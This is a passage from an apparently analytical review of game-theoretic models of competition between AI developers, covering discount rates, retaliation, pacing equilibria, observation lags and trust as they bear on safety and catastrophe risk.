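Fudenberg and Koh include this effect in their model. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so each firm weights a future profit by the chance that no disaster has happened by then. The permanent loss also strengthens the threat of retaliation. At δ = 0.2, that threat is barely enough to sustain complete safety when a disaster wipes out only one generation's profits. When a disaster ends the race, keeping to complete safety is worth more than the best lapse, 0.625 against 0.611.

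Patience does little to raise safety when a developer has few future profits to lose in a disaster, as when a company is about to run out of money.

### Racing for a prize that comes later

Patience lowers safety when speed costs something today and pays off later. Suppose each of two developers has one unit of resources. Developer i spends x_i on speed and the rest on safety, which pays at once, perhaps because customers will pay more for a dependable product. One period later, one developer wins a prize B, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. Developer i's payoff is

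u_i = δB · x_i/(x_i + x_j) + (1 − x_i).

When both competitors spend x on speed, each small increase in that spending costs 1 per unit now and adds δB/(4x) per unit to the expected value of the prize. The cost and the gain are equal at x = δB/4. With B = 2, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases spending on speed from 0.25 to 0.45 and reduces safety spending from 0.75 to 0.55.

The extra speed doesn't benefit the two developers as a pair. One of them wins the prize either way, and equal spending on speed leaves each with a one-half chance of winning, so both would be better off if they cut that spending by the same amount.

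Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, reached a similar conclusion in a general model of conflict over time. The outcome was more inefficient when the parties valued the future more, when conflict was more effective, when the parties started with more resources and when those resources could grow faster. Their model is not about AI, but the effectiveness of conflict corresponds to m in the example if the odds of winning equal the ratio of the developers' spending raised to the power m. Spending on speed then becomes mδB/4 for moderate values of m.

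The effect is larger when the prize lasts. A prize that yields 1 in every future period is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 1 at δ = 0.5, 9 at δ = 0.9 and 19 at δ = 0.95. The prize has this form in Stafford and Trager's model, where the winner receives a benefit and the loser bears a cost in every later period.

A developer who cares a great deal about the distant future, and believes that the winner will shape it, has a strong reason to race but also a strong reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy that future. Which reason is stronger depends largely on enmity, which is how bad the developer thinks a rival's success would be. If it would be nearly as good as the developer's own, avoiding disaster matters far more than winning. If it would be nearly as bad as a disaster, a patient developer may accept a good deal of risk to win.

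The result also depends on the benefits of safety arriving before the prize for speed. If the prize instead arrives immediately and the benefits of safety come one period later, spending on speed is B/(4δ), and raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises safety spending from 0 to 0.44.

### The cost of waiting

Making a system safer often takes time, and the cost of the delay grows with the discount rate r.

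Suppose one developer with no rivals has a system ready to launch. If it launched today, the cumulative hazard would be 0.5, or a 39% chance of disaster. Each month of safety work removes about 5% of the remaining hazard, so after t months the hazard is H = 0.5 · exp(−0.05t). Waiting another month reduces the launch's value to the developer by a fraction r and lowers H by 0.05H. The developer should keep waiting while 0.05H is greater than r.

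| Discount rate per month | Best delay | Chance of disaster after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 46 months | 5% |
| 1% | 18 months | 18% |
| 2.5% | None | 39% |

Competition makes developers act as if they were less patient. Gan shows that each of N equal labs compares the full hazard reduction with Nr, whereas under a rule binding all of them they would compare it with r. This difference comes from the hazard externality, because each lab counts only 1/N of the hazard that its delay removes. If three developers shared the hazard equally in the example above, a rate of 0.25% a month would have the same effect as 0.75%. They would launch after 24 months, with a 14% chance of disaster. A contest for a prize would shorten the wait further.

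For patience to slow labs down, waiting also has to make the system safer. In Gan's calibrated model, labs that learn nothing about safety as time passes have no reason to slow down at any positive discount rate, because slower development only exposes them to danger for longer.

### When each effect matters most

In all these cases, the effect of patience on safety depends on whether the gains from speed come before or after the losses. A developer that breaks a safe arrangement, or risks a disaster that ends the race, gains now and loses later. One that launches early gets its money sooner but accepts a larger risk to the total. Patience favours safety in each of these cases. But a developer that gives up income today to win a prize later is investing in speed, and patience makes that investment more attractive.

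Discounting doesn't affect the choice when the costs and benefits arrive together. In the spending example, if the prize and the benefits of safety both come a period later, δ multiplies the whole payoff, so each developer spends B/4 on speed however patient it is.

The discount rate r can also have no effect on the choice between racing and pacing in a race that goes on indefinitely. Suppose racing makes profits grow at rate a but carries a constant hazard λ, while pacing makes them grow at a slower rate b with no hazard. Starting from a profit of 1 per unit of time, racing is worth 1/(r + λ − a) and pacing is worth 1/(r − b), if r is large enough for both to be finite. Pacing is then worth more if λ is greater than a − b, whatever the value of r. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions for racing and pacing likewise do not depend on r when the hazard is constant, but patience favours pacing if the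 hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety.

Fear of retaliation should matter most in a race with many generations, where rivals can see each other's moves and no single generation settles the outcome. The value of surviving matters most to a developer that a disaster would ruin and that has most of its profits still to come. The later prize is likely to matter most if a lasting lead is worth far more than second place and the developer expects others to bear most of the harm. The cost of waiting matters most when there are no close rivals. When there are, the contest for the prize can create much more pressure than the cost of waiting, as in Gan's illustrative calibration.

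### The chance that the race continues

The δ in the retaliation formula reflects players' preference for early payoffs and, as Dal Bó points out in his 2005 paper, their beliefs about whether they will meet again. If q is the chance that the race lasts another round, the effective discount factor is q · exp(−r). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, treats a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards as δ = 0.8.

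Believing that the race will end soon can therefore undo the effect of patience. Suppose a developer values the next generation's payoffs at 95% of today's but thinks there is an 80% chance that the current generation will decide the race. Its effective discount factor for retaliation is 0.95 · 0.2 = 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.2, so it would no longer keep to complete safety. The same belief brings the final prize nearer without reducing its value, so a single effective δ cannot describe both the weaker fear of retaliation and the nearer prize.

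Expecting other people to be reckless has a similar effect. For the two developers whose race ends with a disaster, a δ of 0.75 is high enough for complete safety. But if an outside group has a 20% chance of destroying everyone at the end of each generation, whatever the two developers do, the developers' effective discount factor drops to 0.6. Their safety level then drops to 0.67 because they have less of a future to protect.

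Retaliation works less well when developers know which round is last. Nobody can punish a lapse in that round, so both developers choose 0.5. Their choices in the round before then have no effect on the last round, so they choose 0.5 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note two exceptions. Cooperation can survive if a single round has several equilibria, because players can threaten to play a bad one in the last round. Polborn's 2025 model, where the least careful developer determines the risk, often has several equilibria. Cooperation can also survive if players think there is a small chance that a rival is not acting purely in its own interest.

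People do not follow the backward argument perfectly, but they learn to follow it more closely. In Dal Bó's games with a fixed number of rounds, cooperation rates began above 20% and fell as participants gained experience. In the final round, participants cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games.

Stafford and Trager describe how an AI agreement could unravel for the same reason. Suppose the state in front pays the laggard in cash to stay out of the race, without sharing its technology. The gap between them widens until the leader could stop paying without setting off a race. The laggard expects this and plans to resume research shortly before then. The leader expects that and plans to stop paying even earlier, so the two may never agree. The deal can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments will then probably continue for a long time. Sharing technology avoids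 the problem by keeping the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race again.

When the developers know when the race will end, surviving still has value to them, but that value shrinks as the end approaches. If a disaster would end the race and δ is 0.9, the two developers choose safety levels of about 0.78, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.50 in the last four generations. They are least careful in the final one, when they have no later generations to protect. If AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable, safety would fall when it is most needed.

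A developer's patience may also vary from year to year, for example when the developer runs short of cash. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, studied firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, which takes the same kind of mutual restraint. He found that collusive prices and profits rise with the level of the discount factor and fall with its volatility.

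In the two-developer race with retaliation, for example, a constant δ of 0.25 is enough for complete safety. But if δ is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability in each generation, complete safety breaks down even though the average is the same. When δ is 0.1, the punishment for a lapse is worth only 0.033 today, less than the 0.0625 gained from lapsing, and patience in other generations does not make up for this.

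### Private and social discount rates

The discount rates in the models are illustrative and are not estimates of the rates that AI developers or their investors use. Gan assumes 0.25% a month, and Stafford and Trager plot their results for δ = 0.95.

A company's discount rate may differ from society's for several reasons. Investors can put their money elsewhere, so they want a return that matches their other opportunities and compensates them for risk. A company may fail or lose the race while the rest of society carries on, so it will give little weight to years in which it may not exist. Its executives may expect to leave long before the full effects of their decisions appear. But some founders may care more about the distant future than most voters do.

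Economists often write society's discount rate as ρ + ηg, where ρ is the rate at which society discounts future wellbeing itself, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. With ρ = 1%, η = 1 and g = 2%, the rate is 3% a year. A company might use 12%. At those rates, a loss 30 years away would count for 41% of its full size to society and 3% to the company.

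Society's discount rate might not be lower than the company's in a world transformed by AI. If AI raised consumption growth to 10% a year, the same formula would give 11%, close to the company's rate. But the growth term is based on the assumption that people will be richer, so it is a poor guide for discounting the losses of people whom a disaster would leave much poorer.

Making a company as patient as society would not make it count harm to outsiders, because a loss that is not part of the company's payoff has zero weight at every discount rate. Greater patience also does not always reduce risk. In the launch example, cutting the discount rate from 1% to 0.25% a month, or from 12% to 3% a year, lowers the chance of disaster from 18% to 5%. But in the race for a later prize, with B = 2 and periods of one year, the same cut lowers safety spending from 0.56 to 0.51.

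## When developers slow down without being told to

How much a developer gains by waiting depends on how fast safety research progresses. Fudenberg and Koh include this in their model of a race between two firms. Under some conditions, the firms hold their systems back until safety research catches up.

### The model

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. A firm at full speed therefore gains one unit of capability per unit of time, and a firm that pauses keeps what it has. A firm's safety level here is the amount by which its speed falls below 1.

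A safety threshold marks the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable of the two systems is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard rate that is either constant or rises with the distance from the threshold. Stopping work does not end the danger immediately, because a system already above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold reaches its level.

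Firm i's profit per unit of time is exp(αA_i − βA_j), where α > β > 0. The firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes that profit shrink at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Racing means developing at full speed. If two firms start level on the threshold, pacing means that both advance at speed g and never face any danger. If one firm is ahead, pacing means that the other races to catch up, while the leader decides whether and when to slow down and wait. The leader in this model is the more capable firm, regardless of which firm moves first.

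### The two cutoffs

Suppose both firms start level on the threshold. Per unit of initial profit, pacing forever is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)), where r is the discount rate. The value of racing forever, R, depends on how the hazard changes as the firms pull away from the threshold. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly R:

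λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β).

Their main theorem concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Can firms pace forever from a level start? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

Each cutoff is a rate of profit growth. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth. If only one slows, it loses (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit growth by as much as before.

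Below the lower cutoff, the danger is too small to justify even the smaller sacrifice, and both firms would rather race than pace. Neither can stop the other from racing. A firm that races from a level start sets the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race. A slower rival only adds to its profits, so its payoff is at least R.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold would slow down even if its rival never did. Slowing removes the hazard until the rival catches up, and that period of safety is worth more to the leader than the growth it gives up. Only the leader can remove the hazard this way, because the hazard depends on the more capable system.

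Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race regardless.

### A leader that slows down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, steeply enough to give an effective hazard of 0.9. When the developers start level at the threshold, the value is 0.4 if they all pace and 0.3448 if they all race.

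Now give one firm a small lead. Its capability is 0.20, exactly on the threshold, and its rival's is 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the rival closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat during that time, because its own progress and its rival's cancel out. What happens next decides whether slowing down was worthwhile:

- If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race too. It ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start.
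- If the rival slows down once it has caught up, both firms pace from then on. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the leader then gets about 0.370.

The failed attempt lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5%, and the successful one raises it by 7%. A leader unsure about its rival would therefore gain on average by slowing down if it thought the rival had more than about a one-in-six chance of following. The required chance is fairly low, but this depends on the lead being small. The leader has to let its rival draw level, so it gives up more when its lead is larger. With these numbers, a leader on the threshold with a lead of more than about 0.29 would rather race forever than slow down at once, even if it knew that its rival would eventually pace alongside it.

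This reverses a result from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the team in front is safer the further ahead it is, because it can give up part of its lead for safety and still win. That isn't possible here, because a leader that waits loses the whole lead.

The unit of time in the example is arbitrary. If r = 3 stands for a discount rate of 10% a year, one unit is 30 years, and the hazard cutoffs are about 1.7% and 3.3% a year.

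### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety research has two opposing effects. It keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. It also lets pacing firms advance faster, so they give up less growth by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first if each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before.

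In a simple example, the hazard is constant at 0.45, so the effective hazard is also 0.45, with α = 2 and β = 1 as before. At g = 0.5, the lower cutoff is 0.5, which is above the hazard, so the firms cannot pace permanently. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, both below the hazard, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Public money for safety research could therefore change how firms compete, as well as make a given system safer.

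Even very fast safety research does not always rule out racing, however. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, whether racing remains an equilibrium depends on how steeply the hazard rises. With r = 3 and g = 1/2, it does for slopes up to about 7.5. As g approaches full speed, that limit falls only to 4, because the extra danger from racing becomes tiny along with the growth a firm gains from it.

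Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, cutting r from 3 to 2 raises that hazard to 1.12, and racing stops being an equilibrium. Raising r to 8 lowers it to 0.41, and permanent pacing fails.

If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience does not affect which equilibria exist, because neither the effective hazard nor the cutoffs depend on r.

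### Threats and taking turns

Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria in which firms can respond to the whole history of the race. Firms could then use a grim trigger, punishing any deviation with a permanent race.

In the repeated race between two developers, a firm that lapsed earned extra profit for one generation before the punishment began. Here each firm sees and responds to a change of speed at once, so a firm that stops pacing gets no head start and only starts a race. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat to race is credible. The threat then sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every point along the path. This holds for a wide class of profit functions. With the exponential profit function, the condition is the same lower cutoff as before, so threats do not widen the range in which firms can pace forever.

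Below that cutoff, racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start level on the threshold and discount the future heavily enough that r + λ_eff > (α² + β²)/(α − β). With α = 2 and β = 1, r + λ_eff must exceed 5. More patient firms might find some other arrangement, but it could not be permanent pacing.

One such arrangement is to take turns, with one firm racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can earn both firms more than pacing in the middle region, if the hazard is constant and r + λ is less than α. A firm's profits then grow fast enough during its own turn to outweigh both discounting and danger. But taking turns brings the firms above the safety threshold, so even when firms cooperate, their most profitable agreement may carry a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

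There is also a limit to the chance of disaster in equilibrium when r is greater than α and safety research moves at more than half of full speed. A firm that pauses can rely to some extent on its rival's caution, because the rival would also lose everything in a disaster. Pausing therefore guarantees the firm a minimum payoff, and no equilibrium can be so dangerous that the firms earn less than that.

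### The assumptions behind the result

The model has only two firms. Since the hazard depends on the most capable system, a third firm that raced regardless would expose the other two to the same danger however slowly they went. Those two might still try to slow the third by threatening to race, but the theorem does not cover that case.

In the model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, firms employ many of the people who do this research, and a firm that slows down could move staff and computing power to safety, which would make pacing more attractive than in the model. But some safety research may require access to the most capable systems, so slowing down could delay it. The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold lies and are completely safe below it. Two real companies could both intend to pace but disagree about how fast that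 allows them to go.

In the profit function, growth depends on capability in the same way at every stage of the race. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that r is greater than α − β, because a race without disasters would otherwise have infinite value. The model therefore excludes races in which profits grow faster than the firms discount them, unless that growth eventually slows.

Because firms count a disaster only as lost profit, the cutoffs are very high in a fast-growing industry. Suppose joint racing would make profits grow at a continuous rate of 60% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed. The firms could pace permanently only if the effective hazard were at least 0.3 a year, which, if constant, means a 26% chance of disaster in the first year. People outside the firms would want them to slow down at a far lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily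 if they took some of society's losses into account.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm does better by racing only if its rival races, so the firms face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Others have debated which of the two describes the AI race, mostly using simpler models in which each side chooses once.

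*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, considers two sides that can each build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. The winner of a race gets W and the loser loses the same amount, unless the winner loses control of its system, which happens with probability q and costs each side K. Building while the other side pauses is then worth (1 − q)W − qK. This is negative, and so worse than pausing, when

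q > W/(W + K).

The crossover is at 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. The crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side that builds while the other pauses cannot lose.

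*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to a claim by Hunter Ash, a social media commentator, that deterrence fails unless the probability of disaster is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that nuclear powers can retaliate after an attack, whereas a country that has stopped developing AI cannot respond once a rival has succeeded. The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because one side could too easily break out of it.

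In the comments, one reader objected that winning might be at least as good as a disaster is bad, for example if a leader expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. If W equals K, the crossover is at 50%, close to Ash's figure. The post's author replied that government decision-makers do not take life extension into account, although the heads of AI companies might. The reader also suggested that losing might not be so bad, since the rival would probably share many of one's values. The author agreed, adding that if losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk is very low. Similarly, below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, the firms do not want to pace even together.

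A stag hunt can still be hard to escape. Under the post's payoffs, a side should pause only if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is at least (1 − q)W/(qK). With K = 9W, this threshold is 81% when the probability of disaster is 12%, and 44% when it is 20%. Just above the crossover, each side has to be almost certain that the other will pause, so Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout still largely applies. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

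Two earlier studies of competition between states also found that the type of game depends on the stakes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace has a chance x, less than one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is less than c. With A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.3, the game changes type at c = 0.16. Despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues do not claim to know which game describes the real race.

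In a longer version of the race, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation becomes easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that normal development earns more than acceleration before it arrives.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, add a gap in capability between the two states. Each state either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe victory. If the winner takes all and the states are equally capable, the preprint's formulas give these results at its lower level of technological uncertainty:

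- Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both equilibria.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

When one state is ahead, the other can choose to race even where two equal states would both pause. Suppose that C is 3 and that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard then races, because it has its best chance of overtaking when the leader pauses. Once C exceeds about 3.6, the laggard pauses as well, and a mutual pause is the only equilibrium.

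Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence about C, because people can sign a letter or found an institute without giving up any lead in the race.

Not everyone accepts that the game has changed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. By contrast, Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that companies are visibly racing but doubts that going fast is clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds.

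Part of the disagreement comes from whether the players can respond to each other. Take Fudenberg and Koh's firms again, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant 0.9. Now suppose, unlike in their model, that each firm must choose between pacing and racing once and keep to its choice forever. From a level start, its payoffs are:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
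|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing has the higher payoff in both columns even though mutual pacing beats mutual racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm cannot count on the 0.417, because a rival using a grim trigger speeds up as soon as it sees the firm racing. The firm then has to choose between 0.400 from mutual pacing and 0.345 from mutual racing, so pacing becomes an equilibrium. With a constant hazard, the one-time choice is a prisoner's dilemma throughout the middle region, from 0.5 to 1.0. The same firms, facing the same danger, can therefore be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma or able to sustain pacing, depending on whether they can see and respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while.

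If firms are in the middle region and can see each other, a government may only need to give each firm good reason to expect the other to pace, rather than make racing unprofitable, because neither firm gains by racing if the other paces. A public rule with a common start date could do this. An announcement by one firm is less convincing, because even a firm that planned to race would have reason to promise restraint, to get its rival to slow down. Below the lower cutoff, neither such a rule nor an announcement would work without enforcement, because each firm would rather race even if it were sure the other would pace.

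## How quickly rivals notice, and whether they trust each other

A developer that slows down does so alone at least until its rival notices. The pacing model's main results leave out this delay because they assume each firm sees the other's speed at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh made the delay a central question in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), written two months before their paper on pacing. *Racing to Ruin* opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" to a question about whether he would call for a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

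### When rivals see a stop at once

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. As in the pacing model, profits depend on both firms' technologies, while the hazard rate depends only on the more advanced technology, the frontier. But here the hazard drops to zero once both firms have stopped, so the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology.

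Once its rival has stopped, a firm that continues a little longer raises all its future profits by some proportion but also risks losing all of them. It should continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate. The discount rate does not matter, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of profits.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to set two limits on the frontier. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly believed, at every moment, that the rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the gain from continuing because it expects a lead it never gets, so it stops only when even that lead would not be worth the danger.

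If firms see each other's stops immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, no equilibrium goes beyond the upper limit. The argument is a backward induction:

- Suppose one firm stops at the upper limit. Its rival sees this and now really does face a competitor whose technology is frozen. A lead is no longer worth the danger, so the rival stops too.
- Either firm can therefore stop at the limit without being left behind.
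- Continuing would be worse than stopping even if the rival's technology stayed frozen, and a rival that also continues makes it worse still. Neither firm goes on.

The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, starting from the last one still developing. The lower limit holds because, by assumption, a rival's progress never makes a firm's own progress proportionally less valuable, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

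The two limits can be close together or far apart. In one example, firms sell the same product and use technology to cut their costs. The limits are 0.51 and 0.59 units of time, and the chance of disaster by those points is 23% and 25%, respectively. In another, firms compete for shares of a growing prize. With one set of values, the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance of disaster is 44% and 78%. Instant observation can stop a race from going on forever, but firms that count only their own profits may still stop very late.

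The rule changes if a powerful system remains dangerous after development stops. Stopping then prevents the hazard from rising but does not remove it, so a high but constant hazard gives firms no reason to stop. Firms should stop when their profit growth falls to λ′/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate, λ is the hazard rate and λ′ is how fast the hazard rate rises as technology advances. A higher discount rate lowers this threshold, so impatient firms race further. A higher background hazard has the same effect, because firms that are likely to be ruined anyway have less to protect.

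### When the news travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, and does not learn exactly when the rival stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses profits to a rival that is still advancing, and the risk of disaster continues.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with the same profit function as in the pacing model, exp(αA_i − βA_j). They set α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, with a constant hazard of λ = 1. The hazard is so high that both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. Per unit of current profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop now and 1.18 if both race forever. A firm that stops gets 0.74 if its rival never notices.

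Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average observation lag is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

which is 15 units of time in this example. Beyond that, a firm that stops alone is likely to wait so long for a response that it would do better to keep racing. Each firm therefore races because the other does, although both would be much better off stopping. Equilibria in which both firms stop also exist, but neither firm can bring one about by going first.

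The longest tolerable lag is inversely proportional to the discount rate r, so doubling r to 0.2 halves the lag to 7.5 units. A higher rate shortens the tolerable lag because a firm that stops is worse off immediately and benefits only once its rival has noticed.

With shorter lags, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would rather stop second because the second firm gains ground on its rival during the lag. If the average lag is 0.1, a firm that stops first gets 8.90, while one that continues until it learns its rival has stopped gets 9.53.

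This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm continues in the hope that the other will stop first. While both continue, each loses about 7.5 in value per unit of time, so a delay of a tenth of a unit loses each firm about 0.75, more than the 0.63 gained by stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when observation is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average lag, provided that competition does not fade and the hazard stays bounded as the race goes on.

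### Doubting that a rival will ever stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if it had good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next allow that a rival may be "crazy", which in their model means that it never stops. A company sincerely convinced there was no danger would behave the same way.

The effect of doubt depends on whether the firms stop together on an agreed date or one stops first and waits for the other. The table shows a firm's payoffs in the same example with an average lag of 2 units.

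| What the firm does | Rival is rational | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on an agreed date, as a rational rival also does | 10 | 0.74 |
| Continues past that date until it learns that its rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, with no agreed date | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races forever, as does its rival | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Stopping on the agreed date is better than waiting for confirmation if the firm thinks there is at least an 8.7% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping first is better than racing forever if that chance is at least 17.4%. These two levels of trust divide the example into three zones:

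- **Low trust (below 8.7%).** No firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust (between 8.7% and 17.4%).** Two rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever. Both outcomes are equilibria.
- **High trust (above 17.4%).** Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this is limited and falls quickly as trust rises. When each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, it is at most about 4%.

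In this example, the required levels of trust are low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a permanent race.

When rivals can observe each other faster, stopping first is safer because a rational rival responds sooner. But each side also loses less by ignoring an agreed date and waiting for proof that the other has stopped. More transparency can therefore undermine an agreement to stop together.

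Fudenberg and Koh show this for a firm that puts the chance of a rational rival at about 8%. When the average lag is longer than about 2.3 units, rational firms can stop together at the start. Between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, firms are too tempted to wait for proof and stopping first is still too risky, so every firm races forever. Below 0.56, stopping becomes possible again, but one firm stops first and the other follows when it finds out. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm by bringing the lag into the middle range, and a larger improvement would undo that harm.

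This result depends on stops being permanent. A firm would lose less by stopping first if it could resume when its rival did not follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that reversible stops also allow firms to threaten to resume. Such threats might keep a race going beyond the upper limit or lead both firms to stop well before it.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time. They also study what happens when firms can hide their progress. Each firm develops models internally and releases them after a fixed lag, L. A model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when it is released.

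Suppose both firms have been pacing, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices nothing until the first faster model comes out, L units of time later. The rival then starts racing too, but its own faster models take another L to reach the market. By then the firm that broke the arrangement has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps permanently because both firms now develop at full speed.

This example uses the earlier values for the pacing model, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. A firm cares how fast its profits grow after allowing for the chance that a disaster ends them. This rate is 0.5 while both firms pace. If one firm breaks the arrangement, its rate rises to 0.6 while its faster models compete with a rival that still appears to be pacing, then falls to 0.1 once both race openly.

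With r = 3, pacing is worth 0.4. The value of breaking the arrangement is

B(L) = (1 − exp(−2.4L))/2.4 + exp(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term covers the period before the rival's response reaches the market, and the second covers the period after. If the rival responded instantly, B would be 0.345, the value of racing from the start. If it never responded, B would be 0.417. Secret racing and pacing are equally good when B(L) = 0.4, so the longest tolerable lag, L*, is 0.61. If the lag is any longer, secret racing is better and the firms cannot sustain pacing.

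Raising r to 4 reduces L* to 0.44. When the hazard is constant, r does not affect whether pacing is possible under instant observation, but it does affect how long observation can be delayed before pacing fails. An impatient firm gives more weight to the early gains from a hidden breach and less to the losses that follow.

The tolerable lag also depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | L* at r = 3 | L* at r = 4 |
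|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

Transparency matters only between the pacing model's two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.0 and above, a firm has no reason to break the arrangement even if nobody would ever find out.

The length of these lags in years depends on how fast the race runs, so they are not estimates of how long AI companies could safely keep a model secret. If r = 3 represents a discount rate of 10% a year, a lag of 0.61 is about 18 years. If profit growth, discounting and the hazard all ran ten times as fast, the same lag would be 1.8 years, and firms would need to learn what their rivals are doing that much sooner.

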